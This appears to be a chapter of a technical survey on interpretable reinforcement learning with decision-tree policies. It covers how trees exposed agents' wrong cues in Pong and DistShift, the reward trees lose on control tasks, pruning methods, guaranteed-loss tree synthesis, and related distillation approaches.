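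## What tree policies have shown about the inputs agents rely on

Researchers have used decision trees to identify the inputs behind agents' decisions in a handful of control tasks and video games. The main support for some of these interpretations is that they agree with physics. Researchers tested others by changing the input in question and measuring the effect on the agent's score.

### Rules that agree with physics

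Marton and colleagues used SYMPOL to train a tree for mountain car that pushes left when the car's velocity is negative and right when it is positive. The car's position mainly determines how hard the tree pushes, which keeps the penalty for its actions low. A force $F$ on a car with velocity $v$ adds energy at a rate of $Fv$, which is positive when both have the same sign. Each push therefore makes the swing larger until the car gets over the top. The tree's return is almost equal to the network's, which confirms that the rule works.

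Other good agents may solve the task differently. *CDT* trained cascading trees, in which one tree computes new features as weighted sums of the inputs and another tests those features. In mountain car, the features mixed position and velocity. The paper suggests that they might estimate where the car is about to be or has just been, though this is only a guess based on the weights.

The paper's cart-pole result is clearer. Both features in its tree put much more weight on the pole's angle and angular velocity than on the cart's position and velocity. Dropping the small weights and rescaling the rest gives a rule that pushes left if $w\theta + \dot\theta < 0$ and right otherwise, with a positive $w$. The hand-made rule from the first section has the same form, with $w = 3$. Dividing $3\theta + \dot\theta$ by 3 gives $\theta + \dot\theta/3$, the angle the pole would reach in a third of a second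 at its current angular velocity, so the rule pushes the cart towards the side where the pole is about to be.

This tree learned from reward alone, so its agreement with a human-written rule is fairly good evidence that the combination matters for balancing. The evidence that the small weights are negligible is weaker, because their size also depends on the units of the inputs. Setting them to zero and running the tree would test this directly.

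*CDT* also fitted trees by imitation, with much less reassuring results. The teacher in LunarLander was a hand-written set of rules, so the paper could compare the trees' weights with the teacher's. The trees matched the teacher's actions in 85% to 90% of cases, but their weights were about as far from the teacher's (0.84 to 0.98 on the paper's distance measure) as from those of random trees (0.83 to 1.01).

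The measure is strict because it treats a set of weights and its exact opposite as far apart, even though both describe the same boundary with the branches swapped. Still, copies made from the same data differed from one another by 0.50 to 0.63. The paper concludes that imitation with such trees is unsuitable for interpreting the original agent. This objection does not apply to the cart-pole rule, because the tree it came from was itself the agent.

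### What a threshold does to a pole

Two controllers can use the same inputs, earn the same return and still move differently. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation*, Al-Tamari and Kadour (2026) recorded a network that balances a pole by applying any force between −3 and 3. They added noise to its actions so that the data would include recoveries from near-falls, then fitted a tree of depth 7 to the data. The tree kept the pole up for all 1,000 steps in each of 50 test episodes, matching the network's return.

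One of the tree's inputs was "pole urgency", defined as $\theta + K_d\dot\theta$ with a constant $K_d$. The tree used this input, but that doesn't independently confirm the cart-pole rule, because Al-Tamari and Kadour supplied the sum. They also report no comparison with a tree without this input.

When the force can vary continuously, the network adjusts it smoothly and holds the pole almost still. Each leaf of the tree outputs a fixed force, so the tree's force stays constant until the state crosses a threshold, then jumps. In the tests, the tree's force switched direction rapidly, which is called chattering, and the pole swung between two angles on either side of upright. Chattering could wear out the parts of a real machine, though smoothing the tree's output might help. In ordinary cart-pole, where every push has the same strength, a network also has to switch back and forth, so chattering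 is a disadvantage of trees mainly when the network can vary its force continuously.

### The opponent's paddle in Pong

The best-known wrong cue comes from the video game Pong, in which two players move paddles up and down to return a ball. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024) introduces SCoBots, agents that convert the game into named quantities before choosing an action. A program lists the objects and their positions, and fixed formulas calculate relations between them, such as distances. A small network learns from reward to choose actions based on these numbers, and VIPER distills that network into a tree.

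The Pong tree tested the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball, although one would expect a player to compare its paddle's height with the ball's. This led Delfosse and colleagues to look more closely at the opponent, and they found that the game makes its paddle follow the ball's height with a small delay. In 100,000 frames of random play, the two heights had a correlation of 99.6%, which made the opponent's paddle an almost perfect substitute for the ball. The researchers suggest that the paddle may even have been the more reliable cue, because the ball flickers.

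The agents were then tested in altered versions of the game, including one where the opponent is invisible but still plays. In the normal game, the SCoBots had scored 17.2 and ordinary networks that play from images had scored 16.4, while random play scores −20.7. With the opponent invisible, both the SCoBots and the image networks dropped to about the level of random play.

In the other version, the opponent returns the ball and then stands still until the agent hits it back. *HackAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2024) found that a PPO network's score fell from 16.0 to −12.6. A network trained on the altered game scored 18.1, so an agent can learn to win it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test with six kinds of network. The scores below are averages of the middle half of the results.

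| Training method | Normal Pong | Opponent stands still |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | 19 | −15 |
| C51 | 5 | −13 |
| i-DQN | 19 | −18 |
| MDQN | 20 | −16 |
| PPO | 18 | −15 |
| IMPALA | 9 | 6 |

C51, i-DQN and MDQN are variants of DQN, and IMPALA is a policy gradient method for large-scale training. IMPALA's small drop is within measurement uncertainty, so agents often rely on the opponent, but not always. Blüml and colleagues suggest several features of IMPALA's training that might explain the exception but leave the question to later work.

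A low score in an altered game doesn't prove that the agent used the wrong cue, because it may react badly to anything unfamiliar. Hiding the opponent leaves this doubt, since it removes an object that was always visible during training. The motionless opponent is a better test because everything remains visible, the ball obeys the same rules, and the main change is that the opponent's height no longer matches the ball's. The few people who played this version for *HackAtari* did no worse than in normal Pong, averaging −12.2 compared with −13.7.

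For the SCoBots tree, the tests confirm what its nodes already show. The evidence about the image networks is less direct, because the tree was copied from a different network that received object positions. The image networks failed when the opponent's paddle was no longer a reliable cue, as expected if they also relied on it. Moving only the opponent in a single image would test this more directly.

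Methods that highlight the important parts of an image had not revealed the problem. Their maps marked the ball and both paddles, so the agents seemed to rely on everything that mattered. Such maps show which parts of the image the network is sensitive to, but not how it combines information from them, whereas the tree showed which two heights it compared.

Delfosse and colleagues corrected the SCoBots by retraining them without the opponent in the list of objects. The new agents scored 17.5 in normal Pong, about the same as before, and could also play against the invisible opponent. Playing Pong therefore didn't require the input that was central to the old tree. Another remedy left the opponent in the list and added a reward for keeping the agent's paddle level with the ball, and those agents didn't rely on the opponent either. Kohler and colleagues correct Atari policies without retraining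 by converting each tree into a short Python program that a person can edit.

### Following the wall in DistShift

In DistShift, a MiniGrid puzzle, the goal is always in the top right corner during training and the lava never moves. The agent observes a small grid of nearby squares, and each test in its tree checks whether a given object is on a given square.

The SYMPOL agent solved this puzzle consistently, but Marton and colleagues found from its tree that it hadn't learned the intended task. It kept the square on its left empty, which in this room amounts to following the wall, and didn't step into lava, but it hadn't learned to go around lava or head for the goal. When they moved the goal and the lava to random places, the agent got stuck. After they retrained it on randomly varied layouts, it solved the altered rooms. Its new tree makes it avoid walls and lava and step onto the goal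 when the goal is in view.

The evidence here is weaker than in Pong because Marton and colleagues show the failure and the repair as example paths, without success rates over many layouts. Their interpretation of the tree is better supported, since the tree they examined was the policy itself.

In both games, the cue was wrong only by the designers' standards. Following the wall always reached the goal in the training room, so the reward didn't favour seeking the goal instead until the layout varied. Removing an input, as in Pong, would have worked poorly here because an agent needs to detect walls to find its way around other rooms.

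Agents can also go wrong while using sensible inputs. In the video game Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo is supposed to climb to her captive joey, but SCoBots tended to stay on the bottom floor and punch monkeys, which earned more points. The fault was in the reward, and the agents completed the level once they received an extra reward for getting closer to the joey. In a skiing game, Delfosse and colleagues first added a reward based on the distance to the next two flags. The agent learned to stop between them, so the researchers had to reward speed as well. A list of that agent's important inputs would have looked reasonable, because a skier should watch the flags.

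### Would altered games have been enough?

Marton and colleagues acknowledge that neural policies fail in DistShift in the same way, and the same is true of most networks in Pong. One could therefore argue that the trees were unnecessary, since moving the goal or stopping the opponent exposes the fault in any agent. In CoinRun, a platform game, the coin was always at the end of the level during training. When researchers moved the coin, they found without using trees that their networks still ran to the end. Blüml and colleagues have since released more than 224 variations of 33 Atari games, and every type of agent they tested scored much lower on them overall.

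The main advantage of a tree over testing an agent in altered environments is that no one has to think of the right alteration first. Researchers had trained agents on Pong for about a decade before this tree drew attention to the opponent's paddle. The advantage is smaller with DistShift, because its designers built it to test whether agents learn the wrong goal, and moving the goal is an obvious change to try.

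A fall in score can also have several causes. When *HackAtari* removed the monkeys and falling coconuts from Kangaroo, a PPO network's score fell from 1,838 to 0, while people's scores rose from 2,344 to 12,200. A network trained on the version without monkeys also scored 0, apparently because it never came across a reward to learn from, so the first network's fall doesn't show that it used the monkeys as a cue. In Pong, a network trained on the altered game won easily, so the game's difficulty can't explain why the score of the network trained on the original dropped.

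Altering the game is still the better way to check a suspicion about which inputs an agent relies on, and it works on any kind of agent. In Pong, the tree helped identify which alteration to try.

### Only the inputs on the list

The Pong tree could show that the agent relied on the opponent's paddle only because the opponent's height was one of its inputs. The object positions came from the game's memory, not from the picture. A tree fitted to pixels would test the brightness of individual pixels, and it would be hard to tell from those tests that it was following the opponent. The Ms. Pac-Man tree in the first section has the same problem.

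A tree's inputs also limit which faults it can reveal. When Blüml and colleagues turned the player's figure red in a boxing game, the scores of all six kinds of network fell from 77–99 to between −7 and −1. These networks clearly depend on colour. Agents that receive object positions hardly react to such changes, so a tree built on positions could not have revealed this dependence, however well it copied a network's actions in the normal game.

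The form of the inputs matters too. Kohler and colleagues found that trees could not come close to their teachers on Atari games by testing single inputs without also testing differences between two inputs. Without the distance between the paddles as an input, the SCoBots tree would have needed many separate tests on the two paddles' heights to approximate that distance, and the comparison would have been much harder to spot. When Delfosse and colleagues removed relations such as this distance from the inputs, the trees did worse in six of nine games. The object-based networks did clearly worse in only one, since a network can calculate differences itself.

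A program that detects objects in images could supply the names. Delfosse and colleagues simulated an imperfect detector that misses 5% of objects and misplaces the rest by a few pixels. Object-based networks still learned comparable policies in every game except Kangaroo. This is encouraging, but the test used networks rather than the trees people would read. Some important information, such as the maze layout in Ms. Pac-Man, isn't an object with a position. The difficulty is smaller in cart-pole or a power grid, where the measurements already have names.

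### Noticing a fault without expecting it

Nothing in a tree marks its mistakes, so a reader may find a fault only after suspecting one. The readers in both games were the researchers who had built the methods, and in DistShift they knew that the puzzle was a test for wrong goals. Later results with SCoBots also support the objection, because readable trees weren't enough to make these agents reliable. Blüml and colleagues found that their performance fell less than that of other types when the games changed, by about 20% overall. But the drop stayed below 30% in only nine of 15 games, and most of those games had become easier for people.

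The Pong case is the best answer to this objection, because Delfosse and colleagues discovered the link between the opponent and the ball only after reading the tree. The ball's absence from the tree looked odd even without a theory about what had replaced it. A reader can routinely check for such gaps by listing the inputs a sound policy should need, such as the ball in Pong or the goal in DistShift, and then looking for them in the tree.

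Such a list will also raise false alarms. Vos and Verwer's four-leaf cart-pole tree balances the pole without testing the cart's position, an input that a cautious reader might have listed. A missing input is therefore a reason to test the agent on an altered task before concluding that it has a fault.

A fairer test of the objection would show one group trees from unfamiliar agents, some of which rely on a planted wrong cue, and have another group only watch the agents play, then compare how well each group finds the faults. It would also need sound trees, because a reader who distrusts every unexpected rule would find all the planted faults but also reject good rules.

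## What a tree costs in reward

A tree may need many leaves to approximate a slanted or curved boundary in steps, and the reward it loses varies widely between tasks. A tree with four leaves can balance a cart-pole, but one capped at 1,024 leaves earned less than half its teacher's reward on a simulated walking robot.

### Steps along a slanted line

Suppose a policy observes two numbers, $x$ and $y$, each between 0 and 1, and should push right when $x + y > 1$ and left otherwise. A single oblique split expresses this rule exactly. An axis-aligned tree can approximate it by cutting the unit square into $n$ columns of equal width and giving each column a threshold on $y$ where the line $x + y = 1$ crosses the middle of the column.

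Each threshold gets two small triangles wrong, one on either side of the column's middle. The two short sides of each triangle have length $1/(2n)$, so its area is $1/(8n^2)$. Together the $2n$ triangles cover

$$2n \cdot \frac{1}{8n^2} = \frac{1}{4n}.$$

Keeping the error to 1% of the square therefore requires 25 columns. The tree needs 24 tests on $x$ to separate the columns and one test on $y$ in each column, so it has 50 leaves. Reducing the error to 0.1% requires 500 leaves.

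The tree needs many more leaves when the boundary depends on more inputs. With a third input $z$ and the boundary $z = (x+y)/2$, the tree has to divide a cube into $n^2$ columns, and the same kind of calculation gives an error of $1/(6n)$. Reaching 1% takes 17 × 17 = 289 columns and 578 leaves. In general, if the boundary depends on $d$ inputs, halving the error multiplies the number of leaves by about $2^{d-1}$.

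Continuous actions are a further problem because each leaf gives a constant force. If the right force equals $x$, the tree is slightly wrong almost everywhere, and it needs 25 leaves to bring the average error down to 0.01. A robot with six motors needs six forces at once, and each leaf holds one complete set. Ten levels for each motor would allow a million different sets. A good policy uses far fewer, but a thousand leaves can still be too few.

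The loss of reward can be much smaller than the error in actions. In the first example with 25 columns, every state that the tree gets wrong is within 0.02 of the line, measured along $y$. If the teacher picks the action with the higher Q-value, the two Q-values are equal on the line, so a wrong choice close to it loses little reward. But a controller that balances something may spend most of its time near the line, and then the tree's errors affect far more than 1% of its actions. Researchers can't determine how much reward a tree loses from geometry alone, so they have to measure it.

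### Forty thousand distilled policies

The largest set of measurements comes from the 2025 comparison by Kohler and colleagues, cited earlier on cloning and DAgger. They distilled neural policies into about 40,000 simpler ones, including linear functions, trees and small networks. They wrote each simpler policy out as a program and compared its reward with the program's size and the time it took to choose an action.

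No kind of policy had the best balance of reward and simplicity on every task. On some tasks, a simpler policy matched or exceeded the reward of a more complex one. None of the policies tested solved Seaquest, a video game in which a submarine shoots at enemies and picks up divers.

Lipton judges a tree either by the whole model or by a single decision. Program size roughly corresponds to the first and running time to the second, so a tree can be fast and still be far too large to read. A linear function uses all its weights for every decision, so its size and running time rise together.

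Running time also depends heavily on the software. In their 2024 study of tree programs for Atari games and robots, Kohler and colleagues timed trees with 64 tests. The same trees took 79 microseconds per action as Python programs and 236 microseconds in scikit-learn, while the neural networks took 466 microseconds in PyTorch. The threefold difference between the two versions of the trees is a reason to compare times only when all the policies run in the same form.

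The failure on Seaquest may have little to do with trees. Kohler and colleagues point out that if the list of objects leaves out the submarine's oxygen level, no policy that uses the list can respond to it. Reward is also a poor measure of success in this game, because a policy gets reward for killing enemies but none for each diver collected. The neural policy and the tree that copied it both failed to bring divers to the surface. When the researchers added one line to the tree that made the submarine go up once it had a diver, the share of cases in which it saved at least one diver rose from 18.6% to 98.5%.

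### Near-parity and large losses

Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, show more clearly what trees lose on individual tasks. They distilled ten published neural policies into trees with at most 1,024 leaves. The figures after the ± signs measure how much the returns varied.

| Task | Teacher's return | Tree's return |
|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 500 ± 0 | 488 ± 59 |
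| Acrobot | −84 ± 25 | −86 ± 44 |
| Mountain car | −101 ± 10 | −102 ± 11 |
| Mountain car (continuous) | 94 ± 2 | 94 ± 2 |
| Pendulum | −174 ± 107 | −207 ± 212 |
| LunarLander | 149 ± 34 | 233 ± 58 |
| LunarLander (continuous) | 262 ± 64 | 236 ± 96 |
| Swimmer | 355 ± 2 | 355 ± 2 |
| HalfCheetah | 8,898 ± 124 | 5,023 ± 356 |
| Walker2d | 3,917 ± 401 | 1,815 ± 1,061 |

The tree kept 56% of its teacher's return on HalfCheetah and 46% on Walker2d, a two-legged walking robot. Both robots have 17 inputs and six motors, so by the staircase argument they should be the hardest for a tree to control. On Swimmer, a simulated snake-like robot with eight inputs and two motors, the tree lost none of its teacher's return, so continuous actions alone don't make a tree fail.

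The Walker2d tree lost more than half the reward but could still walk some of the time. The robot gets a reward of 1 for every step it stays upright, plus a reward for moving forward. Ringer and Tokic chose a return of 1,500 as a sign of steady walking, and the tree's average return was higher. But the returns had a spread of 1,061, so many episodes probably ended in an early fall.

In LunarLander the tree beat its teacher by 84 points. Ringer and Tokic suggest that the teacher was overfitted and that the simpler tree generalized better. The teacher may also have been acting partly at random, which is one of the explanations for why the power-grid tree beat its teacher. SYMPOL's much smaller trees averaged −57 on LunarLander, but the 84-point win shows that a tree can land the craft, so their low score doesn't reflect a limit on trees in general.

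The HalfCheetah result conflicts with earlier ones. VIPER's tree kept 96% of its teacher's return there, but it had nearly 10,000 nodes. Kohler and colleagues report that much smaller trees matched their teacher on HalfCheetah and Swimmer but failed on Walker2d and on Hopper, a one-legged robot. Both teams used SAC teachers built with the same library, so the teachers probably don't explain the difference.

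The way the trees learned is a more likely cause. Kohler and colleagues used DAgger and let their trees test the difference between two inputs. Ringer and Tokic say they followed the same method, but they describe fitting the tree to state–action pairs generated by the teacher, which sounds like behaviour cloning. If so, some of the loss on HalfCheetah comes from covariate shift and would shrink with better training data. The two studies agree on Walker2d, so the evidence that using a tree itself lowers reward is stronger there.

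### Pruning by use

Decision trees often grow to the maximum size allowed. Ringer and Tokic found that cart-pole trees used far more leaves than the task needed, although mountain car trees stopped at 340 leaves even with a limit of 2,048. They tested three ways of shrinking such trees: limiting their depth, removing splits in nodes where one action already dominates, and using Decision-tree Adaptive Constrained Pruning (DACP) to remove parts that the policy rarely uses.

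DACP works as follows:

1. Run the tree and count how often each node is visited.
2. Remove a batch of the least visited nodes.
3. Merge any two neighbouring leaves that give the same action, which doesn't change the policy.
4. Run the pruned tree and measure its return.
5. If the return is too low, undo the removal, split the batch in half and try each half separately.
6. Repeat until no node can go without the return falling too far.

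Step 4 is necessary because a rarely visited node can be vital, like the braking rule of the driving agent in an earlier section. The lowest acceptable return in round $i$ is

$$R_{\min,i} = \min\bigl(\max(R_{i-1} - \Delta,\ \Phi),\ \Gamma\bigr),$$

where $R_{i-1}$ is the return of the previous tree, $\Delta$ is the largest drop allowed in one round, $\Phi$ is the lowest return allowed at any point, and $\Gamma$ is the original return minus $\Delta$. Suppose the original tree earns 200, $\Delta$ is 10 and $\Phi$ is 160. After a round that scores 195, the next tree must earn at least 185. After a lucky round that scores 230, it must earn only 190, because $\Gamma$ stops one good result from raising the bar too far.

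DACP did better than the other two methods on most tasks. On cart-pole, its last step cut the tree from eight leaves to six without hurting performance. On most tasks, the return fell slowly as the tree shrank, then sharply once the tree became too small.

The continuous version of LunarLander was less regular. These are some of the trees that DACP produced on the way down:

| Leaves | Return | Share of teacher's return |
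|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 236.5 ± 95.5 | 89.8% |
| 654 | 219.0 ± 125.5 | 83.2% |
| 126 | 163.5 ± 149.8 | 62.1% |
| 121 | 136.8 ± 157.8 | 51.9% |
| 33 | 194.1 ± 119.0 | 73.7% |
| 32 | 206.4 ± 91.0 | 78.4% |
| 31 | 168.2 ± 157.2 | 63.9% |
| 29 | 185.3 ± 130.5 | 70.4% |

The tree with 32 leaves scored about 70 points more than the tree with 121, but removing one more leaf lowered the score by 38 points. Ringer and Tokic attribute similar gains elsewhere to overfitting, since pruning can remove branches that fit only the training data. Chance probably contributes too, because returns vary so much between episodes. The best of many pruned trees needs another test on new episodes, because its score is likely to be partly luck.

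Still, the table is encouraging. One tree kept more than three quarters of the teacher's return with only a quarter as many leaves as the trees with about 120, whose results alone would suggest that a small tree can't do this task. We therefore have to measure reward for smaller trees too before we can say how much reward is lost by using a readable one.

### Growing only where the tree is wrong

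The opposite approach is to start with a small tree and add nodes where they help most. *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Heat Pump Control Through Asymmetric Differentiable Decision Trees* (Van Puyvelde, Zareh and Develder, 2025) applies this to a simulated house. The teacher, a DQN, chose one of five power levels for a heat pump from the hour, the indoor and outdoor temperatures and the lowest comfortable temperature. Its reward penalized discomfort and the cost of electricity.

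The usual way to distill a soft tree is to fix its depth and train all its nodes together. A tree with seven decision nodes then has three levels everywhere, even where one test would be enough. Van Puyvelde and colleagues train one node at a time. They find the leaf whose action probabilities differ most from the teacher's, replace it with a new test, and leave the nodes above it unchanged. TREPAN also expands the worst leaf first, but it takes into account how many cases reach the leaf.

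They compared uneven trees with full trees at 3, 7, 15 and 31 decision nodes, training on two months of data and testing on 14 further days. Once the trees had enough nodes, the uneven ones came closer to the teacher's reward than full trees of the same size. Their training was also more stable, because a change near the root could no longer disrupt the nodes below it.

Van Puyvelde and colleagues present the rewards as box plots without giving the numbers, and two weeks in one simulated house is a small test. An uneven tree is still a sensible idea, because copying a teacher rarely requires equal detail everywhere. But it can have longer paths than an even tree of the same size. Seven tests can form a chain seven levels deep, so a reader may need more steps to follow some decisions.

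### Choosing the loss in advance

The methods so far produce a tree and then measure what it lost. Kinská, Křetínský and colleagues (2026), in *dtControl 2+ε*, reverse the order. The user states the largest acceptable loss, $\varepsilon$, and their tool looks for a small tree $\mathcal{T}$ with

$$\bigl|V^{\mathcal{T}}(\bar s) - V(\bar s)\bigr| \le \varepsilon.$$

Here $\bar s$ is the starting state, $V^{\mathcal{T}}(\bar s)$ is the value the tree achieves from there, and $V(\bar s)$ is the best value any policy can achieve. The value may be a probability of success or an expected total reward.

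In their example, a robot crosses a grid on a hillside to reach a place that needs repair. Whichever way it tries to move, it has a 10% chance of sliding south instead, possibly into an obstacle. The tool's predecessor, dtControl 2, needs 33 nodes to represent the best action in every state. Leaving out states that don't matter, such as those the robot never reaches, cuts the tree to 21 nodes with no loss. Allowing the probability of success to fall by 0.001 cuts it to five nodes. With this smallest tree, the robot goes up to the top edge, then right to the far edge, then down.

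That route is slightly riskier than the best one because the robot can slide back towards an obstacle as it climbs, but the rule is easy to remember.

The tool finds such trees in five steps:

1. A model checker calculates the best achievable value. The tool collects several equally good actions for a state where it can do so safely, which gives the tree more freedom.
2. The tool drops states where the choice of action matters too little.
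3. It grows a tree on the remaining states and stops splitting where most of them already agree on an action.
4. The model checker calculates the tree's exact value. If the loss exceeds $\varepsilon$, the tool returns to step 3 with stricter settings.
5. For small trees, the tool tries replacing each pair of neighbouring leaves with one leaf. It keeps the replacement that costs least, and repeats this as long as the total loss stays within $\varepsilon$.

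One test in step 2 compares the best and worst play from a state onwards. If the best play succeeds with probability 0.9000 and the worst with 0.8995, the choice made in that state changes the probability of success by at most 0.0005, so the tool can drop the state when $\varepsilon$ is 0.001. Losses from several such states don't add up, because the worst-play probability already includes every bad choice that could follow.

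Kinská and colleagues tested the tool on 38 models, most of them with between 40,000 and 500,000 states. They ran 12 versions of the method and kept the smallest tree for each model. When they allowed no loss of performance, 15 of the 38 trees had at most 15 nodes. Allowing a loss of one in a million raised that number to 28, and allowing a loss of 0.01 raised it to 30, so most of the gain in readability came from giving up a negligible amount of performance.

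For 18 models, the tree shrank to a single node when the permitted loss was 0.01. In one of them, where five processes compete for a shared resource, dtControl 2 had produced a tree with 171,373 nodes. The new tree has one rule, which keeps the first process moving towards its goal. Another model needs only one node because any order of steps eventually leads to the desired result.

A one-node tree specifies a single action, and when that action isn't available, the controller picks an available one at random. Many of the controller's choices are therefore random, so these results don't show that hard control problems have one-node solutions. The trees are small because most decisions in those models hardly matter, which was impossible to see in the older tree with 171,373 nodes.

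The guarantee is much stronger than a good average over test episodes, because the model checker accounts for every possible outcome. But it requires a complete finite model of the environment, which rules out most robots and video games. It also covers only the chosen starting state and measure of success. A loss of 0.01 is tiny for a robot that usually succeeds, but unacceptable for a system allowed to fail only once in a million runs.

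### Mazes and the claim of no trade-off

In one family of tasks, the loss can be exactly zero. Mansour, Moshkovitz and Rudin prove in *There is no Accuracy-Interpretability Tradeoff in Reinforcement Learning for Mazes* that every maze with $k$ obstacles in $d$ dimensions has an optimal tree policy of depth

$$O(\log k + 2^d).$$

For a flat maze, doubling the number of obstacles adds only a few levels to the tree. The paper also gives an algorithm that builds the tree.

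The theorem assumes that the obstacles are boxes with sides parallel to the axes and that the whole map is known. It also assumes that the agent has a single goal, moves one unit at a time along one axis, and gets a reward of −1 for each move. Moves must either always succeed or fail with the same fixed probability everywhere, and a failed move must leave the agent where it was. The hillside robot doesn't meet this last condition, because it can slide in a direction it didn't choose.

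The proof is easiest to follow in two dimensions. We extend every side of every obstacle into a line across the whole maze and draw two more lines through the goal. These lines cut the maze into rectangles, each entirely free or entirely blocked. An agent in a free rectangle can reach any of its corners without hitting anything. The proof shows that at least one shortest route to the goal passes through one of these corners and then continues from corner to corner. This reduces an infinite maze to a finite network of corners, which a standard shortest-path algorithm can solve.

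The tree first finds the agent's rectangle by binary search, testing the middle line, then the middle of the remaining half, and so on, which is where $\log k$ comes from. It then compares the routes through the rectangle's four corners, adding the distance to each corner and the distance from there to the goal. Within one rectangle, each comparison tests a weighted sum, so it fits into an oblique split. In $d$ dimensions there are up to $2^d$ corners to compare.

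Such a tree is hard to read despite its low depth, because its total size grows much faster than its depth. Ten obstacles give up to 21 lines in each direction and up to 22 × 22 = 484 rectangles. Finding the rectangle takes about ten tests, and choosing a corner takes three more. With 100 obstacles, a decision takes about 19 tests, but there are up to about 41,000 rectangles, each with its own comparisons below it. A person could check one move but could hardly understand the whole policy from the tree.

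The leaves in the construction are also more complicated than single actions. A leaf holds an instruction such as "go to this corner", which means moving along one axis until the position matches the corner's and then along the other. A map of the maze with the corners marked would probably explain the policy better than the tree.

The theorem shows that optimal play in these mazes needs only short decision paths. It doesn't prove that a tree small enough to read can be optimal, and it doesn't cover tasks such as balancing or running. The paper leaves open whether similar results hold for other kinds of noise and for tasks beyond mazes.

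### What oblique splits buy

If a tree loses reward because it approximates a slanted line with stairs, the obvious remedy is to let it use slanted lines. Kohler and colleagues allow only the simplest kind, a test of the difference between two inputs, such as "the ball is more than 5 units above the paddle". Such a test is as easy to read as a test on one input.

On Atari games, trees without such tests score far below their teachers, and adding nodes doesn't close the gap. Trees of 64 nodes that used these tests matched or beat their teachers on six of eight games.

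A tree limited to differences would still have to approximate some rules in steps, such as $x + y > 1$, which uses a sum, and the cart-pole rule $3\theta + \dot\theta > 0$, whose weights are unequal. Full oblique splits can express both rules but are harder to read.

Even differences between inputs can take too much memory to search. The Seaquest program lists 172 numbers, which form 14,706 pairs, and Kohler and colleagues ran out of memory on games of this size. They solved the problem by removing inputs that never change, such as the horizontal position of a paddle that only moves up and down, which left 54 numbers and 1,431 pairs for Seaquest.

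In Tennis the trees fell short even with 64 nodes. The players can be on either side of the net, and each side requires a different strategy. Kohler and colleagues trained a 32-node tree for each side and added a test that chooses between them. This combination did better than a single 64-node tree of about the same total size. The greedy algorithm had apparently failed to find this first split, which a person who knew the game could supply.

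### Linear functions in the leaves

Another remedy is to keep the splits simple and put a formula in each leaf instead of a fixed output. If the correct force equals $x$, one leaf containing that formula is exact, while a tree with fixed outputs needs 25 leaves to get the average error down to 0.01.

In *On the Performance and Robustness of Linear Model U-Trees in Mimic Learning*, Green and Sheppard tested trees of this kind that predict Q-values. Each action has its own tree, each leaf predicts the value as a weighted sum of the inputs, and the agent takes the action with the highest prediction. The teachers were trained with a variant of DQN.

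On cart-pole, the trees predicted Q-values closely but played badly. Their median errors ranged from 1.1 to 3.3, on a scale where no Q-value can exceed 100, yet they kept the pole up for only 15 to 75 steps. The teachers kept it up for all 500 steps, and random actions for about 21. For one teacher, pruning the trees reduced the median error from 3.3 to 1.2, but the time they kept the pole up fell from 19 steps to 17.

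Accurate predictions of action values can still lead to poor play because the agent only uses the differences between them. If pushing left is worth 80 and pushing right is worth 79, an error of about 1 is enough to reverse the choice. The size of the error is therefore a poor guide to how well the tree plays unless we also know how far apart the actions' values are. A tree that predicts actions directly doesn't have this problem.

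Green and Sheppard also found that teachers with similar scores can produce trees that perform very differently. For each task, they trained two teachers that performed equally or nearly equally well but differed in how well they coped with noise. In mountain car, trees copied from the less robust teacher never reached the goal and scored −200. Trees copied from the more robust teacher scored about −154, close to that teacher's −141, even though the trees' value predictions were less accurate. They suggest that a flawed student drifts into states where a less robust teacher gives poor guidance. This explanation fits the effect of covariate shift on other students. If it is right, the same problem would also limit DAgger, which relies on the teacher's answers in those states.

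### Cells around typical states

A third approach doesn't use a tree. In *Critic-Driven Voronoi-Quantization for Distilling Deep RL Policies to Explainable Models*, Deproost, Steckelmacher and Nowé (2026) place centre points among the states. The states nearest each centre form a region called a Voronoi cell, and a separate linear function calculates the action in each cell.

The method starts with one cell and fits its function to the teacher's recorded actions. It then looks for states far from the cell's centre where the teacher's Q-function gives the cell's action a low value. It places new centres among those states, refits all the functions and repeats. Deproost and colleagues compared this with a version that places new centres at random.

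| Task | Teacher's return | Return, centres guided by Q-values | Cells | Return, random centres | Cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple navigation | 15.2 | 13.5 | 3.6 | 13.4 | 6.4 |
| Mountain car (continuous) | 93.7 | 90.8 | 5.8 | 91.9 | 14.4 |
| LunarLander (continuous) | 161.8 | 154.8 | 55.9 | 160.8 | 152.0 |
| BipedalWalker | 313.0 | 226.0 | 116.7 | 195.1 | 363.8 |

The guided version lost little on the first three tasks and needed far fewer cells than the random version. On BipedalWalker, another two-legged robot, it lost 28% of the teacher's return. The random version lost even more with three times as many cells, so adding cells doesn't necessarily help.

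In mountain car, one run needed only three cells, and a person can read all of them. In the middle cell, around the bottom of the valley, the force is

$$F = -1.846x + 39.945v - 1.567,$$

where $x$ is the car's position and $v$ its velocity. At $x = -0.57$, a car standing still gets a force of about −0.5, which pushes it left and up the nearer slope. When it comes back through the same point at a velocity of 0.03, the force is about +0.7 and speeds it up. One formula covers both halves of the manoeuvre, where a tree with constant leaves would need a separate leaf for each. On the right-hand slope the force is always 1, full power towards the goal.

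The formulas are much harder to understand on larger tasks. BipedalWalker has 24 inputs and four motors, so each cell needs 100 numbers for its functions and 24 for its centre. The 117 cells therefore need about 14,500 numbers, more than twice as many as a network with two hidden layers of 64 units. A reader can still examine a single decision, because only one cell applies at a time, but the policy as a whole is no simpler than a small network.

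The borders between cells are harder to read than a tree's splits. Each border is the set of states equally far from two centres, so it is an oblique split that can involve every input. Deproost and colleagues acknowledge that these borders may be too complex to give any insight. The borders also depend on the units of the inputs. In mountain car, the position varies about 13 times as much as the velocity, so the distances depend mostly on position. This is presumably why the three cells lie side by side along the track. With different units, the same states could be divided quite differently.

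## What a tree costs in accuracy on supervised tasks

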